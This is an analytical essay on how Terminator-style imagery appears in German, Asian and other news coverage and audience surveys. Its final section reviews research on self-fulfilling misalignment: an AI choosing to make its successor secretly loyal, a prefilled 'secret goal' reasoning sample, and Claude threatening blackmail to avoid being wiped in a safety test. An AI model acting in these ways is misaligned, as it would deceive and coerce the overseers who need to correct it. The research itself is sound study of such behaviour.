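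Kieslich and colleagues used topic modelling, in which a program groups words that tend to occur in the same articles and estimates how much of each article belongs to each group. The program doesn't use the meanings of the words, so people have to read the typical words and some sample articles and then name the groups. The researchers ended up with 25 topics, and the table shows eight of them. The last column gives the number of articles in which a single topic made up more than half of the text.

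| Topic | Share of all coverage | Articles mostly about it |
|---|---|---|
| Events, such as trade fairs and lectures | 5.49% | 130 |
| Politics | 4.97% | 109 |
| Robotics | 4.57% | 25 |
| AI in fiction | 4.20% | 85 |
| Ethics | 3.75% | 31 |
| Medicine | 3.74% | 110 |
| The distant future of AI | 2.73% | 27 |
| Military | 2.35% | 45 |

Business dominated the coverage. An earlier German study by Fischer and Puschmann, which Kieslich and colleagues summarise, had a similar result. Business topics made up 42.5% of the more than 16,000 articles and blog posts it covered from 2005 to 2020.

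The title *Everything, but hardly any science fiction* is slightly misleading. The average share for the 25 topics was 4%, and fiction got slightly more than that, and more than medicine or ethics. But this topic consists of articles about novels, films and television programmes, so it includes reviews of robot films whether or not the newspaper connects them to real software. Coverage of AI in the arts also rose and fell with the release of major books and films.

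The typical words of the fiction topic hint at which works the journalists had in mind. They include "Tatort", a German television crime series that has run since 1970, and "Maria". That could be the woman in *Metropolis* whose name the robot shares, or Maria Schrader, who directed *Ich bin dein Mensch* (2021), a German film about a woman who tries out a robot partner, or someone else. No Hollywood title or character is on the list. The list has only a few words, so this is slight evidence that German arts pages wrote about German fiction as well as American films.

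The topic on AI's distant future is more relevant to the uprising plot, because it covers superintelligence and predictions of utopia or disaster. Its distinctive words are the German for humanity, consciousness, philosophy and mind, along with "Hawking". The physicist Stephen Hawking had warned that AI could end the human race. A German journalist writing about human survival could therefore quote a famous scientist instead of mentioning the films.

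Kieslich and colleagues measured what articles were about, which comes closest to measuring borrowed frames. Their method can easily miss a single name. If a 600-word article about a bank's chatbot opened with a joke about Skynet, the program would still count it as business news, because hundreds of other words would be about customers and costs. Even a few hundred such jokes would hardly change the percentages, so the low share for fiction doesn't show that German journalists rarely mention *The Terminator*.

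### What German pictures show

Complaints about robot pictures were common in Germany before anyone had counted the pictures. In *Terminator won't save us* (2018), a blog post for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet, Isabella Hermann objected that German media illustrated AI with the Terminator, Ava from *Ex Machina*, the humanlike Cylons of *Battlestar Galactica*, or robots that looked like them. German researchers had set up the hashtag #notmyrobots so that people could post misleading examples. The collection shows that such pictures exist, but it leaves out ordinary ones by design.

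Researchers who followed the *Codebook on Visualizations of Artificial Intelligence in News Media Coverage* (2024) classified 818 pictures that accompanied AI articles in six national newspapers and magazines, including the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, *Die Zeit* and *Der Spiegel*. Of these, 150 came from 2019 and 668 from the twelve months beginning in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

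People were by far the most common subject, making up 44% of everything the coders recorded in 2019 and 45% in the later period. Most were the scientists, managers or artists the article was about. Robots fell from 16% to 7%, while computers rose from 9% to 13%.

These percentages understate how common robots were, because a single picture can contain several things. The coders noted each kind of thing at most once per picture, so their counts can be used to estimate how many pictures included a robot. The estimates are roughly 35 of the 150 pictures in 2019 (23%) and 67 of the 668 in the later period (10%). The share fell by more than half, but the number of robot pictures almost doubled because newspapers were publishing so much more about AI.

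Editors seldom chose a picture of a robot for articles about generative AI, which writes text or makes images. Only 8% of such articles in the later period had one. Robots were more common in articles about learning by trial and error, a method engineers often use to train real robots. Editors also used robots as a symbol in articles about AI in general. *AI in the German Media*, a study of four years of newspaper coverage, draws a similar distinction between "AI-in-particular" and "AI-in-general".

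This study measured borrowing in images, but only roughly. The codebook has separate codes for angels, devils and ancient gods, and none for film characters, so a red-eyed metal skull and a smiling white android would both count as humanoid robots. A film still can count towards the category for cultural debate about AI, but only if the article is about that film. If an editor put a still from *The Terminator* above an article on job cuts, the coders would record only a robot and miss the kind of stock reference that would show Hollywood's influence on ordinary news.

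The coders also recorded how the picture and headline together presented AI. Opportunities were the most common frame in both periods (27%, then 22%), with risks close behind (22%, then 21%). The risks included surveillance, unemployment and alienation, so many of these articles were probably not about machines escaping control.

*Robots and Code* (Krause, 2024) looks only at German quality media's articles about the risks and dangers of AI, published between January and September 2024. Krause observes that journalists use science fiction imagery, such as androids and streams of code, particularly when they describe AI's potential dangers. This evidence also concerns images, and because it comes from a case study of selected articles, it shows where the imagery tends to appear but not how common it is in the news as a whole.

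The two studies are easy to reconcile. Suppose one AI article in five is about danger, and half of those carry a picture of a robot while articles on other subjects carry none. A researcher who sampled all AI articles would then find robots in only 10% of them, while one who sampled only the warnings would find them in half.

### The skull on the cover of *Der Spiegel*

At the end of February 2026, the news magazine *Der Spiegel* published an issue with the cover line "Tödliche Intelligenz" ("deadly intelligence"). Below it was a robot's head, half human face and half metal skull, with one blue, almost human eye and a glowing red dot for the other. The article inside, "Die Todesmaschine" ("The death machine"), opens with a horror film and ends with a warning of apocalypse. In between, it discusses language models misused for cyberattacks, drones over Ukraine, autonomous combat jets and Chinese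 robots. In the subtitle, the magazine compares the rise of AI to the invention of the atomic bomb and urges humanity to rein in the machines while it still can.

The cover's image is the clearest sign of borrowing. Its half-metal face with one red eye closely resembles the damaged Terminator, and it is very unlikely that the design developed independently in Hamburg. The cover's focus on human control is much weaker evidence, and the cover doesn't name a film.

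An AI image generator made the picture, so Hollywood's imagery could have spread by a route that didn't exist when Polish distributors commissioned a poster for *The Terminator*. Image generators learn from huge numbers of captioned pictures, and many of the menacing robots among them presumably come from films, posters and fan art. A request for a deadly robot might therefore produce something like the Terminator's face even if nobody at the magazine had asked for it.

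Matthias Kettemann and Frederik Efferenn criticised the issue in HIIG's *Forget the “killing machine”* (2026). They argue that the cover makes AI look both human and demonic, and that a robot with a face is easy to fear because it looks like something that acts on its own. They also say the article treats very different systems as a single AI. It describes autonomous weapons vividly without using that term, although states have been negotiating about such weapons under the United Nations since 2014. Readers learn nothing, they add, about the systems that already help decide who gets a loan, which posts stay online and who works which shift.

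The criticism of the picture is convincing, because a drone and a language model have no face, and giving them the same one suggests that they are the same kind of thing. Kettemann and Efferenn's broader argument, that machines have no intentions and do not simply act but are deployed by people, is weaker. It fits poorly with the tests in which Claude threatened to blackmail engineers, though nobody had instructed it to. They also object that the article gives estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, 25% from Anthropic's Dario Amodei and 10 to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, without any context. More context would have helped readers, but such statements are news when they come from people who build these systems, and a journalist can report them without being influenced by films.

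Some frames in German newspapers come from English-language non-fiction. In 2026 the *Stuttgarter Zeitung*, a regional newspaper, asked whether a super-AI would lead to the end of humanity, under the headline *„Wenn es jemand baut, sterben alle“*. The headline is a German version of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of a 2025 book by the American AI safety researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. A coder who had only the categories "Hollywood" and "local" could not classify this headline, because its frame comes from abroad but not from Hollywood.

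The Berlin daily taz has a topic page called "Terminator" that lists articles about AI and robotics alongside reviews of the films. One of the articles, from August 2026, is about humanoid robots and has the headline "Der Tag der Abrechnung" ("the day of reckoning"). German audiences know those words from the title of *Terminator 2*, but the article's introduction attributes them to the science fiction writer Ray Bradbury. Finding out whether the headline came from the film, Bradbury or both would require interviewing the person who wrote it.

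*Der Spiegel*, which has also used skulls, had put Karl Marx on its cover by late August 2026, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *Marxism, AI and Der Spiegel’s fear of revolution* (2026). The site, a partisan source, treats the cover as a sign that capitalism is in trouble. It also connects the cover with AI and lists unemployment among the article's keywords. A magazine worried about AI and jobs can use Marx as shorthand, since German readers need no more explanation of him than of the Terminator.

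### How a rare picture can be prominent

Every study described so far counted articles or pictures, and none weighted the results by audience, even though one cover can reach more people than dozens of articles. In a hypothetical example, a magazine prints 100 pictures about AI in a year. 20,000 people see each of the 99 pictures inside, and two million see the one on the cover, at newsagents or on their phones. The cover is 1% of the pictures but gets just over half of all views.

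Weighting articles by readership could make a large difference in Germany. *Bild* is the country's best-selling newspaper, but its print, Sunday, regional and online editions together supplied only 2.7% of the articles that Kieslich and colleagues analysed, and they excluded its subscriber-only articles. The researchers who studied pictures left out tabloids because an initial search had found few illustrated articles about AI. If *Bild* writes about AI only occasionally but uses a killer robot when it does, its readers will have a different impression from those of the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*. AI coverage in regional newspapers is also erratic. At the start of the Covid pandemic, it dropped to between a fifth and a third of its peak. Someone who reads only a regional paper may go for weeks without seeing an article on AI but still see the cover of *Der Spiegel* at the station.

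Portraits also do not compete with robots as pictures of AI. A photograph of a professor above an article about machine learning shows readers what the professor looks like. Almost half of what the coders recorded was people, and those pictures do little to change readers' idea of AI. The skull's main competitors are chips, computer screens and the ChatGPT logo. Computers appeared about twice as often as robots in the later period, so the skull probably has stronger competition than it did in 2019, although microchips are less memorable and less frightening than a skull.

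For these reasons, rare images could be prominent. Only asking German readers would show whether they remember the skull better than the microchip.

### The English baseline

Low figures for German-language newspapers would suggest resistance to Hollywood only if the figures for English-language ones were higher. People who work on AI have often complained that journalists turn the public against the technology by using Terminator pictures. Garvey and Maskal (2020) tested whether the press is biased against AI, using software that scores the tone of a text, and their results did not support the claim.

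Tone is separate from the four levels of borrowing. A cheerful article about a robot vacuum cleaner can begin with "Hasta la vista, dust", and software that scores an article's words does not analyze the picture of a metal skull above them. Garvey and Maskal's result is therefore evidence against the belief that killer robots have made AI news negative, but it does not show how often killer robots appear in the news.

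British and German news articles about AI cover similar subjects. Kieslich and colleagues consider their German results a close match to those of a 2018 study by Brennen, Howard and Nielsen, which described the debate in British media as led by industry.

The evidence on pictures is less consistent. Kong (2019) compared news photographs of AI in the *New York Times* and *China Daily*. People appeared in 72% of the American newspaper's pictures and 85% of the Chinese one's. When the pictures showed an AI application, it was typically a humanoid robot. By contrast, Zhai and colleagues (2024) used software to sort the pictures in news articles from the website AI Topics. They found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. This could mean that English-language news uses more pictures of robots than German news does. It could also reflect the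 choice of website, or the difference between a program's categories and a human coder's. None of these studies applied the same codebook to English and German newspapers from the same year, as a fair comparison would require.

If Hollywood's images are uncommon even in the *New York Times*, their scarcity in German newspapers is weak evidence about German culture. Serious newspapers in both languages write mainly about companies, and they can illustrate those articles with photographs of executives.

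### Chinese and Indian news

Countries differ most clearly in tone. Wang, Downey and Yang (2023) compared British, Chinese and Indian media using Cave and Dihal's four pairs of hopes and fears. *Navigating the AI Hype* (Kuai, 2025) reports that they found more "AI anxiety" in the British media, while the Chinese and Indian media more often presented AI as an economic opportunity.

This evidence covers frames and, to some extent, plots, since uprising is one of the eight categories, but it doesn't cover names or images. A British article about call-centre workers who fear for their jobs counts towards "anxiety" even if it never mentions Skynet. The eight categories would also miss any story that exists only in Chinese.

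Many of India's leading national newspapers are in English, so the Indian result may not hold for newspapers in Hindi or Tamil. It does show that a country's newspapers can differ in tone from Britain's. Similarly, *China Daily* is a Chinese state newspaper published in English, largely for foreigners, so Kong's figures cover pictures chosen by Chinese editors but not the ones most Chinese readers see.

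Kuai studied Chinese-language journalism by interviewing 18 journalists in Mandarin between February and September 2024, for 40 to 90 minutes each. Eight worked for national outlets, five for provincial ones, two for municipal newspapers and two for private media companies, and one was a freelancer. Kuai asked how they defined AI, whether they thought there was hype around it, what difficulties they had covering it and how they saw their role in relation to government policy.

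By "AI", the journalists mostly meant generative AI, and they named products such as ChatGPT, Sora, Baidu's Ernie and Kimi. They described it as a way to save time and money, but complained that it makes things up. One said that most of its output "read like bullshit". Some compared AI's importance to that of the steam engine, electricity and the internet. A journalist for a national news agency worried a little about jobs but expected higher productivity to give everyone more freedom.

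These comparisons suggest that the journalists think of AI as part of industrial history rather than through fictional machines, local or foreign. But no question in the interview guide was about films, novels or pictures, so a reporter who grew up on *The Terminator* or *Doraemon* had no particular reason to mention either. The interviews are therefore good evidence about frames but provide almost no evidence about the other three levels.

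The journalists' accounts show one way the question of control can enter Chinese news. They said that their AI coverage mostly follows events such as summits, product launches, cases of misuse and new regulations. One described listening to experts disagree at forums, some saying that AI was far from human abilities and others that safety rules were needed at once. A reporter who writes up this disagreement will produce an article about whether humans can control AI, with a panel of experts as its source.

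### State priorities as an explanation of tone

The optimism of Chinese news about AI could come from government policy rather than from friendly robots in Chinese stories. In 2017 China's State Council declared AI essential to national development and competitiveness, and China aims to lead the world in it by 2030. State media therefore have a reason to report on progress towards that goal. The journalists Kuai interviewed wanted their work to follow the national strategy, and one of the roles they most often described was the "loyal facilitator", a journalist who supports the authorities' aims.

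The uprising plot would be awkward for a government that presents itself as in charge of AI. Chinese journalists do criticize AI, but Kuai cites a 2024 study by Ji and colleagues, who found that this criticism is usually about the power of platform companies, while the state appears as a responsible guardian. In such coverage AI can be dangerous, but the danger comes from a greedy company and the government can deal with it. A newspaper could keep to that pattern even if everyone in its newsroom were a fan of the Terminator films.

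Researchers could test the two explanations because they lead to different predictions. If the stories people grow up with explain the tone, Chinese news should be unusually positive about AI and robots but not about gene editing or nuclear power. If policy explains it, the tone should be similar for every technology the state promotes, and more critical in private financial magazines than at the national news agency. Kuai's sample included journalists from both kinds of outlet, but only two worked for private companies, which is too few for a comparison. Researchers would also need to analyze what the outlets printed, which interviews cannot replace.

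Policy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because German news is also mainly about business, and the German government has no comparable control over the press. Kieslich and colleagues link this focus to journalists' reliance on press releases. But the German government did affect when newspapers wrote about AI. Coverage rose when the government published its AI strategy at the end of 2018, peaked early in 2019 and rose again in 2021 at the time of the European Union's proposed AI Act. Köstler and Ossewaarde compared the government's vision of AI with the frames in German news in *The making of AI society* (2021), and concluded that the government uses its vision to preserve the status quo.

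Other differences have little to do with robots or censorship. Kieslich and colleagues took their broad categories from a study of Chinese discussions of AI on the messaging service WeChat and the website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. They had to drop one category, education, because they found no such topic in the German articles. Perhaps schools and universities were a bigger part of the story in China.

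Robots may be becoming a less common image of AI in both countries. Their share in German pictures fell after ChatGPT appeared, and the Chinese journalists, interviewed in 2024, thought first of chatbots. A culture reporter for a provincial Chinese newspaper told Kuai that people stop thinking of something as AI once it becomes commonplace, and that AI seems mysterious only while their impression of it is vague. If that is right, everyday use of AI may be displacing both Hollywood's images of machines and local ones.

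### Spanish, Arabic, Japanese and other languages

Kieslich and colleagues group Vergeer's 2020 study of the Dutch national press with studies that found mostly positive coverage and a growing emphasis on business. Like their own study, it provides evidence about subjects and frames.

None of the studies discussed here gives figures for newspapers in Spanish, Portuguese, French, Russian, Japanese, Korean or Arabic. German results are a poor substitute because conditions differ across languages. Germany has no robot as famous as Japan's Doraemon. Spanish-language newspapers serve some twenty countries with different governments and film markets, and Arabic newspapers may get much of their technology news from foreign agencies.

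A count in any of these languages should record names, images, plots and frames separately. It should also distinguish articles by a newspaper's own reporters from translated agency copy, which mainly shows which agency the newspaper subscribes to.

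## What audiences outside English say

Readers may remember very little of what newspapers print, so finding out whether they think about AI through Hollywood's machines requires asking them. In December 2022 and January 2023, the polling company YouGov put ten questions from Bode and colleagues to 508 people in France, 510 in India, 508 in Japan and 511 in the United States. The researchers had originally planned to compare China, Japan, Russia and the United States, but YouGov did not get legal approval from the Chinese and Russian authorities, so they used France and India instead.

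For their survey on AI in war, Bode and colleagues adapted four of Cave and Dihal's eight stories to a military setting. In the dominance story, AI produces smarter weapons that can attack people or protect them. In the uprising story, a malevolent superintelligence overthrows its creators. In the gratification story, AI becomes a friend, guardian or servant. In the alienation story, military AI raises the questions of what it means to be human and whether a machine can learn it.

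The new wording improved the uprising story, which had been vague in the 2019 British survey. Anyone who said yes to this version had recognised something close to the plot of *The Terminator*. But the new wording weakened the alienation story, changing it from one about people who come to prefer machines to each other into a philosophical question that is hardly a story. Because both stories changed, the results cannot be compared with the British percentages.

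### Which stories people know

Respondents first said which of the four kinds of story they knew from books, comics, films, television or games. Bode and colleagues report that most people in all four countries knew them. Dominance was the best known, followed by alienation, uprising and then gratification.

Japan fits this summary badly. For gratification, 48% of Japanese respondents chose "unsure", so a majority can have known the story only if almost nobody answered "no". Dominance may have ranked first because of the news. The survey took place during the first winter of the full-scale war in Ukraine, when drones were in the headlines every day, and people don't mentally separate what they have read in novels from what they have seen on television.

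Indians and Americans knew the stories best and were least often unsure. Bode and colleagues suggest that stories from English-language works may resonate more in English-speaking countries. But the Indian respondents answered in English, which most Indians could not have done comfortably. People who join an online panel and answer in English have probably seen more American films than the average Indian. Only the French and Japanese respondents answered in another language, so the survey covers two audiences outside English rather than three.

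Respondents next said which of the four stories had influenced their thinking most. Dominance came first everywhere, and uprising came second in France, India and the United States. In Japan, uprising, alienation and gratification all had little influence, and 34% said none of the four stories had influenced them, compared with only 9% in India. The French answers were much like the American ones.

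One possible explanation for the Japanese result is a lasting national tradition, in which Doraemon and Astro Boy gave people other ideas of what a robot does. There are at least two more ordinary explanations. Bode and colleagues cite research finding that East Asian respondents tend to avoid extreme answers in polls, and the Japanese respondents were hesitant throughout this one. The subject may also have made them reluctant to answer. Several wrote that they were against war, or that Japan has no army, and people who see military AI as other countries' business may well say that no story about it has influenced them. Asking the same question about AI in hospitals or schools would help to separate these explanations.

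Friendly robots in fiction did not make the Japanese respondents view armed robots favourably. When they wrote in their own words about what the four stories had missed, only one said anything good about AI weapons. Several described Japan, a country famous for its robots, as lagging behind, which surprised Bode and colleagues.

### Answers in people's own words

One question was whether the four stories overlooked any other important implications of AI that respondents had come across in their own country's popular media. More than a quarter of the Indian respondents named works, mostly films, and especially *Robot* (the Hindi title of *Enthiran*), *2.0* and *Ra.One*. Japanese respondents tended to mention whole genres, such as anime, though *AI Amok* also came up.

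No French respondent named a French story about military AI. Some quoted a line attributed to the Renaissance writer François Rabelais, that science without conscience is the ruin of the soul. In answer to a later question, one person said the Swedish television series *Real Humans* had shown them why AI needs laws. Others mentioned Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, as did an Indian respondent who complained that films always show military AI breaking them. Hollywood was thus not the only foreign source of the French respondents' ideas about AI.

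The Indian answers are the best evidence in the survey against the view that Hollywood supplies the default picture of AI. Many respondents named Indian films, even though they were comfortable in English and the question did not ask for titles. However, the answers show only which films people named, and an Indian who names *Enthiran* may still have a Hollywood-style uprising in mind.

The lack of film references in the French answers is harder to interpret. The survey was about war and the question was about implications, so a viewer who had seen Godard's *Alphaville* had no particular reason to mention it. Another 31% of French respondents answered that they didn't know. But a quarter of the Indian sample named films in response to an equally awkward question. France probably has no film about a dangerous robot that is nearly as popular as *Enthiran*.

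The last two questions were about whether popular culture had influenced respondents' thinking on regulating military AI, and how. On the first, 57% of Indians, 51% of Americans and 39% of the French said it had, while 51% of the Japanese were unsure. On the second, 76% of respondents in Japan answered "I don't know", as did 58% in France, 50% in India and 42% in the United States.

A further 15% of the Indian answers were unusable. Some people had pasted in sentences from websites, and others had apparently let an AI write the answer, only weeks after ChatGPT came out. That leaves at most 35% of Indian respondents with a usable explanation, although 57% had just said that popular culture influenced them. People can easily tick "yes" without knowing what has shaped their opinions. Most people who did write something favoured regulation without mentioning any film or book. Bode and colleagues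 decline to judge how much popular culture matters here.

They interpreted the survey answers as texts, did not test them statistically or relate them to age or gender, and say they do not aim to generalise or to show cause and effect. The percentages still give a rough guide, but a gap of a few points between two countries is not evidence of a real difference.

### Is the Terminator overrated?

Bode and colleagues report that people in all four countries readily connected the uprising story with English-language works such as *The Terminator*. But many respondents were more concerned about bad people using AI, or about AI breaking down, so the researchers suggest that the Terminator might be less influential than many people assume.

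A Frenchwoman may think of Schwarzenegger as soon as someone mentions a robot uprising and still worry more about a dictator with ten thousand drones. In that case she has adopted the name and knows the plot, but the way she frames the subject comes from somewhere else.

The evidence for the second observation is weaker than it looks. Much of the concern about bad intentions comes from the question about what the four stories had overlooked. Uprising was one of the four, so respondents had reason to write about something else. Several French respondents still wrote about losing control of AI. When people chose the most influential story directly, uprising came second in three of the four countries, which is some evidence against the view that it is overrated. The first observation also has a gap, because Bode and colleagues do not say how many people named *The Terminator*, so "readily" could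 mean fifteen people or two hundred.

Concern about malicious people was especially prominent among the Americans, few of whom are likely to have seen *Enthiran* or *AI Amok*, so it probably comes more from experience of other people than from films. Both films have human villains, though, and could also contribute to this concern.

A small Indian survey supports the idea that people can watch a lot of Hollywood science fiction without absorbing its usual fear, that AI will escape human control. *Shaping Machines in Our Image* (Negi, Negi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 151 students and researchers at the Central University of Jammu in March 2025. Almost half (47.6%) watched Hollywood science fiction at least three times a year, compared with 25% for Bollywood science fiction, and 67.5% agreed that such films had influenced their views of AI. Yet they were more concerned about unethical use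 of AI (3.57 on a five-point scale) than about AI escaping human control (2.82), which concerned them about as much as job losses (2.84).

The ranking of these fears is more trustworthy than the scores, because the scale was oddly labelled, with 2 meaning "concerned" and 3 meaning "neutral". Two-thirds of the respondents were studying computing or electronics, and fewer than a quarter of those invited took part. The comparison of Hollywood with Bollywood is also doubtful, because Negi and colleagues list *Robot* and *2.0* as Bollywood films. Both are Tamil, and respondents who knew this may not have counted them.

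### What people want from AI

Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024) begin *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* with the Japanese film *Sayonara* (2015), in which a robot reads poems to a dying woman. They contrast it with *The Terminator* and *Her*, and suggest that the difference reflects how people see themselves. In their account, European Americans tend to think of a person as a separate individual who acts on the world, while Chinese people tend to think of a person as part of surroundings that also act on them. If so, we would expect European Americans to want control over AI and Chinese people to want a connection with it.

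To test this, they analysed online answers from 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people. Each participant read a short description of a future AI that might, for example, manage a home, teach or help to protect endangered species. They then rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for people to control this AI and to feel connected with it. European Americans rated control 4.21 on average and connection 2.61. Chinese participants rated them 3.72 and 3.81, and African Americans 4.08 and 3.13.

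Participants also chose between nine pairs of descriptions of their ideal AI. Ge and colleagues scored the two options 1 and 2, so an average of 1.82 means that 82% chose the second. Converted in this way, five of the nine results look like this:

| Preferred an AI that | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| has feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| has autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
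| takes part in social situations | 20% | 35% | 66% |
| needs care from people as well as giving it | 17% | 31% | 59% |
| deals with people on its own terms | 20% | 20% | 52% |

These are large differences. The Chinese participants were younger, more often male and higher on their country's income scale than the others, but the differences in the overall scores remained when Ge and colleagues adjusted for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. The difference over control was the smallest of the main results. Chinese participants also wanted to control AI, though less strongly, and their average was still well above the middle of the scale.

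Ge and colleagues did not ask anyone which stories they knew, so we can't conclude that Chinese people want a friendly, emotional AI because they grew up with friendly robots and missed *The Terminator*. The same wish can follow from very different stories. One woman in Chengdu might want an AI with feelings because she loved the robots in Xia Jia's fiction. Her neighbour might want one because he has seen *2001* and thinks that a HAL with some sympathy for the crew would have let Bowman back in. Someone else who has seen *2001* might want an AI with no feelings or autonomy.

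African Americans and European Americans have had the same chances to see *The Terminator*, but 44% of African Americans and 24% of European Americans wanted an AI with feelings. If wishes can differ this much between people with access to the same films, a difference between Americans and Chinese people is poor evidence of a difference in films.

The explanation that Ge and colleagues prefer is not well established either. They measured how people see themselves in relation to their surroundings only in a pilot study, which used separate samples from the main one. They can therefore show that the groups differ both in this and in how much they want a connection with AI, but not that the people who feel part of their surroundings are the ones who want that connection. Experience of real products, government policy and what people have read in the news could all contribute to the difference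 in attitudes to AI.

A smaller comparison, *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), shows how easily such results can support opposite conclusions. It asked 60 Chinese and 52 German participants to judge statements about AI in ten years' time, on scales that could go below zero. The Chinese participants gave the idea of AI as a family member an average value of 20%, and the Germans gave it −13.3%, which fits the stereotype of an East that is friendly to AI. But the Chinese participants also saw more risk in AI that surpasses human abilities (7.4%, against −26.7% for the Germans), a statement very close to the one the British survey used for uprising. The samples are too small to give either result much weight.

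Attitudes also differ between English-speaking countries and Western Europe. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* compared Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States with Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. People were typically most negative about AI's effect on jobs, the news media and older people. These concerns have little to do with machines that start a nuclear war, so English speakers' longer exposure to Skynet may not explain why they are more negative.

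### Asking about the films themselves

There are many surveys of opinion about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of them, counts 99 papers on AI in general, most of which deal with how the public perceives AI or whether people trust it. Asking about fictional machines is a more direct way to measure Hollywood's reach. In a 2019 poll for the German Informatics Society, the Allensbach Institute, a German polling organisation, asked which machines with artificial intelligence people knew from films, books or comics. According to Futures Garden's *AI and science fiction*, part of a master's thesis, 76% of Germans aged 16 and over cited the Terminator. Yokogawa's *Artificial Intelligence*, a company blog post, gives the number of respondents as 1,283 and reports that 65% cited R2-D2, the small robot from *Star Wars*, and 59% cited K.I.T.T., the talking car from the television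 series *Knight Rider*.

This is strong evidence that the Terminator's name has reached a public that mostly watches films in dubbed versions. But the results also depend heavily on the question. Asking directly about fictional machines brings them to mind, and with shares as high as 76%, people were probably picking names from a list. Hardly any of the Britons who described AI to a friend in the 2019 survey mentioned *The Terminator*, but that doesn't mean they know the film less well than Germans do.

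Yokogawa says the three machines represent AI in people's minds, but the question was only about which ones they knew. All three are American, so the result supports the view that Hollywood's machines are known everywhere. It gives less support to the idea that Hollywood exports mainly fear, since R2-D2 and K.I.T.T. are loyal helpers. A German who knows robots only from American films and television may have seen more friendly ones than hostile ones.

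Far fewer Germans expect a machine takeover than know the Terminator. In a survey of 1,004 people aged 16 and over, commissioned by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 20% believed that machines would one day take over the world. If this figure held at the same time as Allensbach's figure of 76% who knew the Terminator, then about three-quarters of those who knew the film did not expect a takeover, even if everyone who expected one knew it.

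Bitkom remarks that science fiction evidently often shapes the image of AI, but its figures could equally reflect a general distrust of the technology. Among people over 65, 25% expected machines to take over, compared with 15% of those under 30. The older group was also more likely to think that AI would fall short of high expectations (37%, against 22%), which *The Terminator* would not lead them to believe.

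Even Allensbach's question cannot show which machine people think of first, because respondents could name several. A better survey would ask people to name one fictional machine, without giving them a list and before mentioning war or danger. Asking people in Tokyo, Chennai and Lyon in their own languages would show whether Doraemon, Chitti or the Terminator comes to mind first.

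## What stories about AI do to a language model

Language models learn partly from the same stories that give people in Tokyo or Lyon their idea of a robot. The language of those stories can change how an AI system behaves only if stories have a lasting effect on models.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, describe how such an effect could arise. In their account, the assistant is one of the many characters that a model learned to imitate in pretraining, and post-training selects and refines it. No developer can provide examples for every situation, so the assistant may sometimes act as similar characters did in the pretraining text. Self-fulfilling misalignment would occur if many of those characters were AIs that deceive people or fight to survive. (Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend.)

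In one example, researchers asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other assistants and wrote the start of its private reasoning for it, an unfinished sentence about not revealing "my secret goal of". The model continued with "making paperclips". Post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, so the idea presumably came from the model's pretraining text. But the AI that turns everything into paperclips comes from philosophical writing about AI risk, not from Hollywood. The researchers had also strongly prompted the model to name a secret goal.

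### Four models with different reading

Tice and colleagues trained their models from scratch so they could control the text used to train each one. The models had 6.9 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small by current standards. The basic training data was 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of general web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of longer and better documents in a stage called midtraining.

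The researchers trained one model on this text unchanged. For another, they removed every document that matched a blocklist of AI terms and menacing fictional machines such as HAL 9000. This took out about 9% of the text, which they replaced with repeats of other documents. They trained two more models on the original text plus documents written by other AI systems, which made up about 1% of the total. In one set of these documents, AIs gave in to temptation, while in the other they faced similar temptations and behaved well.

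The researchers then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can either make the new model share its developers' goals or make it secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The extra documents covered 2,671 of these situations, and the researchers held back the other 1,503 to see whether any effect would carry over to situations the documents hadn't covered. They also gave all four models the same post-training and tested them again. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

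| What the model read | Covered questions | Held-out questions | Covered questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Text without discussion of AI | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Ordinary text plus misbehaving AIs | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% | 9% |

For the last column, the instructions also described the model as a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

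The fall from 45% to 31% is the best evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment, because it comes from removing text that was already on the web. The documents about misbehaving AIs are less convincing evidence, since they raised the rate by only six points on the questions they covered and had no effect on the held-out questions. Perhaps ordinary text already contains so many dangerous AIs that adding a few more makes little difference. The documents about well-behaved AIs had a far larger effect, which carried over to the held-out questions.

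After post-training, the model that had read extra documents about misbehaving AIs chose the misaligned action less often than the one that had read only ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to correct. Timing also seems to matter. When they added such documents only in the last 1% of training before post-training, the model chose the misaligned action 73.5% of the time, and still did so 43% of the time after post-training. These results suggest that reading more about evil AIs does not always make a model behave worse. Because each model cost about $35,000 to train, the researchers trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be chance.

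Tice and colleagues also tried fiction on its own, adding 5,219 out-of-copyright stories to the midtraining text. The stories were rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huck in *Huckleberry Finn*. They contained more text than the documents about well-behaved AIs but worked much less well. The researchers point out that most of a novel is about scenery and other characters. The shorter documents also dealt with the kinds of dilemma in the test, which Huck's companion never faces. A kind AI in a long story may therefore do little to change how a model acts when someone threatens to shut it down.

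### Claude and the blackmail test

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude had threatened to blackmail people in Anthropic's safety tests. In the best-known test, the model handles a company's email. It learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair.

Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. Training that was supposed to make Claude harmless might have rewarded the behaviour by accident. Training in other skills might have produced it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left a gap, which Claude filled with expectations from pretraining. They favour the third explanation. At the time, nearly all the safety training consisted of ordinary chats, in which the model had no email account or other tools to misuse.

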